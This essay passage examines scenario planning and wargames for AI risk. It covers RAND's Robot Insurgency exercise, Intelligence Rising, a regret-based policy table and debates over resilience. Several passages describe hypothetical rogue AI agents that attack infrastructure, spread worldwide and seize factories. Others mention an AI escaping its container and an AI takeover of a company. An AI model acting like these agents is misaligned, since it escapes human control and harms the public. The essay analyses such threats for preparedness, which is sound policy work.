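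This is the most famous success of scenario planning, but it is one company's experience, and the story comes mainly from the planner. Controlled evidence is scarce. One of the better tests, published by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green in 2002, used six real conflicts. People who only read about a conflict predicted its outcome correctly 28% of the time, and game theorists managed 37%. Groups who acted out the roles reached the real outcome 64% of the time. By contrast, Tetlock's political forecasters gave less coherent probabilities after elaborating scenarios. Role-playing may work better because participants have to respond to people who push back, which doesn't happen when someone imagines a future alone.

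Even an accurate exercise may not change anything. In 2019 the US health department ran one called Crimson Contagion, about an influenza pandemic that started in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Officials found that they would run short of protective equipment and that they disagreed about who was in charge. Both problems were still there when COVID arrived a few months later.

### How an AI exercise runs

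A tabletop exercise needs roles, a crisis, a sequence of turns, and a way to decide what the players' actions lead to, which organisers call adjudication. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND designed to last two hours and require no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people play the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present.

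In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the first turn begins after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, argue about their options and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows why. The players advise the president again and then reconsider what they recommended in the first turn. A notetaker records what they argued about and what they wished they had.

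RAND's organisers write the second turn beforehand, so this format involves little adjudication. Intelligence Rising works more like a game. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and was given firmer rules the next year. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. They choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and the facilitators work out the consequences, which shape the next turn.

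### What the players did

Intelligence Rising's facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years and found that races between teams tended to make the simulated world less stable, and that avoiding catastrophe usually took international cooperation. Teams reached agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

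RAND has run more exercises than this, but much shorter ones. Rich Girven, who helps run them, has counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now refers to hundreds of simulations. The organisers say their aim is preparedness, not prediction.

In all four runs covered by the Robot Insurgency report, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to forestall a Chinese attack elsewhere, perhaps on Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning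 how to disable dangerous robots. They found that they had no list of what to unplug first, and they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident. These players asked most urgently for better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Sarma and colleagues report that in a third set of exercises, covered in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players' advice varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much time they thought they had.

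### What the designers put in

Races repeatedly turned out to be dangerous in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but this should not be counted as 43 separate pieces of evidence. The games would probably produce this pattern whether or not it is true of the world. The game was built to simulate a race, with the same prize for every team and consequences for cutting corners that its designers chose. The players also mostly know what the exercise is about and may behave as they think governments and companies do in AI stories.

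RAND's results have the same problem. The players in Robot Insurgency concluded that knowing who was behind the attack was crucial, but the exercise withholds that information in its first turn. Many thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but the scenario set the extent of that spread in advance. The players were also not a typical group of officials. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 33 were analysts at RAND or other research organisations, and 11 of the 17 current or former officials took part in the same run.

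Umpiring can distort results too. When Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in May 1942, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two of their aircraft carriers. A senior admiral overruled him, and one of the carriers was soon back in the game. In the real battle a month later, American bombers sank four. Umpiring a game about AI is harder because nobody knows how well a rogue system would fight. Green's role-players imitated people well, but someone playing a superhuman AI has to guess what it would want and can't think of the moves that only it would find.

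Organisers could find out how much their rules matter by changing one at a time. They might run 20 games in which the first company to build powerful AI wins nearly everything and 20 in which the second does almost as well. If teams raced just as hard in both sets, the winner-take-all prize would not explain the racing. Organisers could also recruit half the players from people who doubt that AI is dangerous.

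Some findings need no such test, because anybody can check them outside the game. If the players can't say who has the authority to switch off a fleet of delivery robots, a lawyer can find out whether anyone has it. If they ask for manual controls at waterworks, an engineer can check whether the controls exist. Exercises seem most trustworthy when they reveal this sort of gap, and least trustworthy when people use them to predict how a crisis would end.

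### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Planners can also compare policies across several scenarios and pick one that does reasonably well in all of them. Suppose a government is considering three policies and three futures. The table gives the total cost of each policy in each future, in billions of dollars, including any damage the policy fails to prevent. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Quiet decade | Rogue agents attack power and water | Engineered pandemic | Largest regret |
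|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Cyberdefence programme | 15 | 30 | 115 | 55 |
| General resilience | 10 | 55 | 60 | 25 |

General resilience here means backup power, manual controls, emergency stocks and spare hospital beds. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best policy for that scenario. If rogue agents attack, waiting costs 100 and the cyberdefence programme costs 30, so waiting has a regret of 70. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would choose general resilience, even though it is the best policy in only one of the three scenarios. It can make this choice without agreement on how probable each scenario is.

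But the planners had to choose the scenarios. If they had left out the pandemic, the largest regrets would be 70, 15 and 25, and the cyberdefence programme would win. The calculation is correct either way, but its result depends on whether the planners thought of a pandemic.

The method also depends on probabilities. If the two disasters are equally likely, waiting gives a better result on average as long as their combined probability is below about 19%. This threshold is still useful, because people who could never agree on a figure may agree that it is above or below 19%. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a large-scale version called robust decision making. A computer tests a proposed policy in thousands of simulated futures and identifies the conditions in which the policy fails. Planners then judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. They have used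 the method on the Colorado River, where they have good models of rainfall and reservoirs. They have no comparable model for AI, so they would still depend on a few futures that people thought of.

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues sort policies in a similar way. Some policies, such as having officials who can evaluate AI systems, make sense whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as strict safety rules that assume it is near, depend on the date, and for those they say the government should decide in advance what would make it reconsider. One trigger they suggest is an AI that completes several-week software projects on its own. Leading agents can already do a day's work, so that trigger may be met soon.

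Current practice falls well short of this. Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential forecasting models and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Decision-makers make little use of forecasts, annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and planners are inclined to prepare for comfortable futures. The review is not a systematic survey of the literature, and language models wrote most of its text under the researchers' direction. It largely assumes that AI will keep advancing and doesn't develop a scenario in which progress stalls, although a stall would change which policies look sensible.

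### What scenarios cost

Rehearsing one future makes it more familiar than the others, which can lead people to overestimate its probability. It can also make that future more likely, because forecasts influence the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned to meet. Similarly, officials who have repeatedly played out an AI race with China may find it easier to start one.

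Published scenarios may also reach the wrong readers. In a 1999 memo found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. AIs also learn from published text. In Anthropic's experiments, training Claude on stories about well-behaved AIs improved its behaviour, so stories about treacherous AIs might make behaviour worse.

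Authors can reduce these risks by leaving out how the attack works. A waterworks manager needs to know that the pumps may stop, and can prepare for that without learning how an attacker got in. The engineers who have to fix the vulnerability need those details, but the author can share them privately.

Vivid cases can also skew policy. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and he asked the country's most senior general whether it could happen. The general reported that the problem was much worse. The following year Reagan signed a directive on computer security, which gave the National Security Agency so much influence over civilian systems that Congress reduced the agency's role in 1987. The film drew attention to a real weakness but presented it as a military one.

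Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that "sci-fi scenarios" of rogue AIs mainly express fear and don't point towards realistic changes in policy. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, accepts, though, that an AI might hack its way out of its container. The complaint is fair for many newspaper articles but too broad as a general rule. Few scenarios are more like science fiction than Robot Insurgency, yet its players came away asking for backup communications and off switches.

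A subtler kind of capture occurs when the worst case alone determines the choice of policy. If somebody adds human extinction to the table and puts its cost at a million billion dollars, any policy that might reduce that cost slightly will have the smallest regret, however improbable extinction is. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. The harm from excessive precaution is harder to see, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The Canadian think tank CIGI ran a day-long exercise with the government in 2025. Its *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to address "the most challenging scenarios" immediately, partly on the grounds that they are becoming more plausible. Without a condition like plausibility, that advice would set no limit on precaution.

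### General resilience or specific defences

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would rely less on any particular story. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning the models and keeping them out of the wrong hands will not be enough. They therefore want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part and resilience, which they call the most neglected part, becomes central. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species.

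Resilience is valuable because it doesn't require a correct guess about what will go wrong. A hospital with its own generator keeps working whether a rogue agent, a foreign army or a storm has cut off the electricity. Jackson (2026) adds an economic argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. If damaging AI incidents become regular, a country's gains from AI will depend on how much is left after it has paid for the damage.

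Some countries may be becoming less resilient. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Manual controls are little use if the engineers who knew how to work them have all retired.

Some defences work only against a threat that somebody has identified. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences. This does nothing to stop a cyberattack, and nobody would think of it without first asking how a person might obtain a virus. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes such screening in its programme, along with monitoring for outbreaks and ways to trace an attack to its source. So even a plan for resilience contains measures against one particular danger. Similarly, the early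 warning system that the players in RAND's pandemic game wanted most would not have helped the players facing rogue agents.

The two approaches can be combined. In the worked example, suppose that DNA screening costs an extra $5 billion and, together with general resilience, reduces the damage from the pandemic from $50 billion to $10 billion. General resilience alone now has a largest regret of $35 billion, because a better policy exists for the pandemic. Resilience with screening has a largest regret of $30 billion, so it is the better choice by this measure, but only planners who had included the pandemic would have considered it.

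Specific scenarios can also lead people to general defences. Dubber and Lazar imagined a self-copying cyber agent in some detail, and this led them to recommend manual controls and paper records. Both measures would help in many other emergencies.

A more serious limit of resilience is that it helps a society recover only if people are still in charge. Spare hospital beds would not weaken Agent-4's control over OpenBrain. Kapoor and colleagues would probably answer that such stories assume a superintelligence can overcome every practical obstacle, a view they call technological determinism. If they are wrong, the defences that matter are those that work before a takeover, and most of those require someone to have thought about how it would begin. Resilience should work better against gradual disempowerment, because a country whose officials and engineers can still work without AI can take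 tasks back from it.
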